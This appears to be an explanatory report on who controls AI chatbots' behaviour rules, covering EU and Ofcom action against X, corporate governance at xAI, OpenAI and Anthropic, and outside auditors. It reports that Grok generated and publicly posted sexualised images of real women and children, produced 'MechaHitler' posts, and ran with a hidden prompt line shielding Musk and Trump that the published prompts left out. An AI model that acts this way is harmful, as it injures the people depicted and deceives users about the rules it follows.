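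X is also asking an EU court to annul the decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

The plan could make the effects of any further change to X's content rules easier to measure, but it doesn't prevent X from making one. Hickey and colleagues lost access to Twitter's data partway through their study of hate speech, and the plan should make that less likely to happen to researchers in Europe. Researchers may be able to study Grok's public replies in the same way, because these are also posts on X, but they would still have no access to private conversations with Grok.

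Under a separate arrangement in Britain, X sends the media regulator, Ofcom, quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had doubts about how well X was removing illegal posts.

### Grok's sexualised images

The strongest official reaction to any AI model's behaviour so far was over sexualised images, not politics. From late December 2025, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and many used it to make women, and sometimes children, appear undressed. Grok posted the results publicly.

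The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, or 41% of the posts it reviewed, but counted only images of women.

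The figure for children is less certain. It is 0.5% of all the images, which implies that the researchers found only about 100 in their sample, so chance alone could make the true number about a fifth higher or lower. The estimate also covers sexualised images, some of which may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even with a generous allowance for error, Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of children in less than two weeks.

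X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers. It changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for any user. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. Musk denied that Grok had generated illegal images and said users were responsible.

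Regulators moved quickly at first and then slowed down.

| Regulator | Investigation opened | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | Whether X protected users from illegal images and children from pornography | Open, and narrowed in October to illegal content |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | No decision by early December |

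X imposed its wider restriction within nine days of Ofcom's first contact on 5 January, before any regulator had issued a ruling. The threat of penalties and the public outrage probably both contributed, and there is no good way to separate their effects. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to block a site. But Griffiths, Ofcom's head of online safety, concedes in *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, that this process is not especially fast. He also told the committee that it can be hard to collect fines from overseas sites with no British assets.

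British law also covers platforms much more fully than chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not apply to a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could investigate illegal images that Grok posted on X, mainly because xAI had built the chatbot into a social network, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

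The EU case raises a similar question about what counts as part of a platform. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act mentioned Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely connected to it, so X should have assessed its risks. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid scrutiny of a chatbot by treating it as a separate product.

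Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems built to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A developer that serves Europe can no longer drop this safeguard just because its owner dislikes it. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best approach while regulators have yet to enforce the laws they already had, and the slow progress of both investigations supports her view.

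Lawmakers could agree on this ban because hardly anyone defends the images. They would find it far harder to agree on how a chatbot should discuss immigration or gender. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, so the Commission could in principle examine a political slant in Grok's replies on X. But the investigation it announced in January concerns illegal content, gender-based violence and users' wellbeing.

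### Published rules

A company that publishes its rules can still change them, but it can't easily hide the change. Twitter deleted a sentence on misgendering from its policy without announcing it, and archived copies revealed the deletion. xAI withdrew the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump as soon as users exposed it.

Public exposure of a rule change is most likely to get it reversed when the change embarrasses the company. Meta published every edit to its hateful conduct policy and faced heavy criticism, but it has reversed nothing major because its executives were willing to defend the new rules on television. xAI itself published Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction on GitHub, and it brought back a version of the instruction within a week of Grok's Hitler posts.

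Published rules also leave out a lot, including the training data and usually the output filters. After the South Africa incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, but the published prompts lacked a line that was in use. A public copy generated automatically from the running system would be more trustworthy than one that staff update by hand, but it would not reveal a slant that came from training.

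### Who controls the company

Twitter was an ordinary listed company, so Musk could take it over by paying its shareholders enough. Through SpaceX, he now has firmer control of X and xAI than those shareholders had of Twitter. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, states that Musk will be able to decide the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of directors. Other investors who dislike Grok's answers can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote him.

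At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT and can remove them. In February 2025, under an earlier form of this arrangement, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board unanimously refused. Twitter's board had accepted Musk's offer for the company in 2022 and then sued to make him complete the purchase.

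The nonprofit was less effective against OpenAI's own management. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its employees. The Foundation's influence over the Model Spec is also indirect, because it can choose only the directors, who oversee the executives, who oversee the staff who write the rules. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, which makes either board less likely to overrule the other.

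Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the Trust in 2023 to choose a growing number of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust controls who sits on the board but does not edit the behaviour rules. The dispute with the Pentagon did not really test the Trust, because the chief executive wanted to keep the two limits. The Trust would matter most if a future chief executive wanted to give them up.

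Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave the company many more investors who will lose money if a principled refusal drives away customers, as its refusal of the Pentagon's terms did. Shareholders do not get a vote on Claude's constitution, but under the Trust's original design, a large enough majority of them could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If that provision still applies, the Trust's independence depends partly on who buys the shares. The listing is only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet that it has affected Claude's rules.

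### Outside assessors

Outside assessors could see much more than the public does. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

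These groups mostly study dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour and the inner workings of models. None is known for testing political slant, though they would be well placed to do it. An assessor inside the company could ask to compare versions of a model trained with and without a particular rule, which outsiders normally cannot do, or could read the instructions given to the people who rate answers. But assessors agree the scope of their work with the company, so they might need permission to test for slant.

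More audits are due under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say what the auditors will examine.

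An auditor could help without taking a position on political questions, such as those about Musk or South Africa. For example, the auditor could check whether one employee can change a chatbot's system prompt without approval, as xAI said happened in February 2025. That check would not have caught the instructions xAI approved in July.

For now, journalists and academics do most of the public testing of how AI models answer political questions, usually from outside the companies and after a model's release. Federal agencies can also request bias test results under the "woke AI" purchasing rules, but they work for an administration with its own view of what bias is.

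### When a safeguard blocks a correction

Any safeguard that stops a bad owner from changing the rules can also stop a good one from fixing a mistake. Google could quickly withdraw Gemini's false pictures of historical figures because it did not need anyone's approval. A binding rule against loosening enforcement would have made it harder for Meta to reduce its mistaken removals. People who believe the old platform rules leaned left have good reason to worry about safeguards that would have made those rules permanent.

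The same problem is more serious with laws, because they are harder to repeal than a company policy and the people who write them have political views too. US officials call the Digital Services Act censorship. When the Justice Department backed X, it accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach", while a Commission spokesman said that the EU enforces its law objectively. The fine is a weak example of censorship, since X can comply without removing any posts. The broader duty to reduce risks to public debate gives regulators more room for political judgment, and a different Commission might use it differently. In the United States, if Congress turned the "woke AI" order into a statute, including its description of DEI as a dogma, a later president could not simply revoke it.

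Rules about procedure avoid much of this difficulty. A law or a company charter could require a developer to announce changes to its political instructions, keep the old versions public and record who approved each edit. These duties would apply equally whether the owner wanted a more conservative or a more progressive chatbot. They would need an exception for emergencies, so that xAI, for example, could have switched off "MechaHitler" without waiting for a notice period. They would not have stopped Meta from changing its rules in January 2025, because Meta announced the changes openly and Zuckerberg had the authority to make them.
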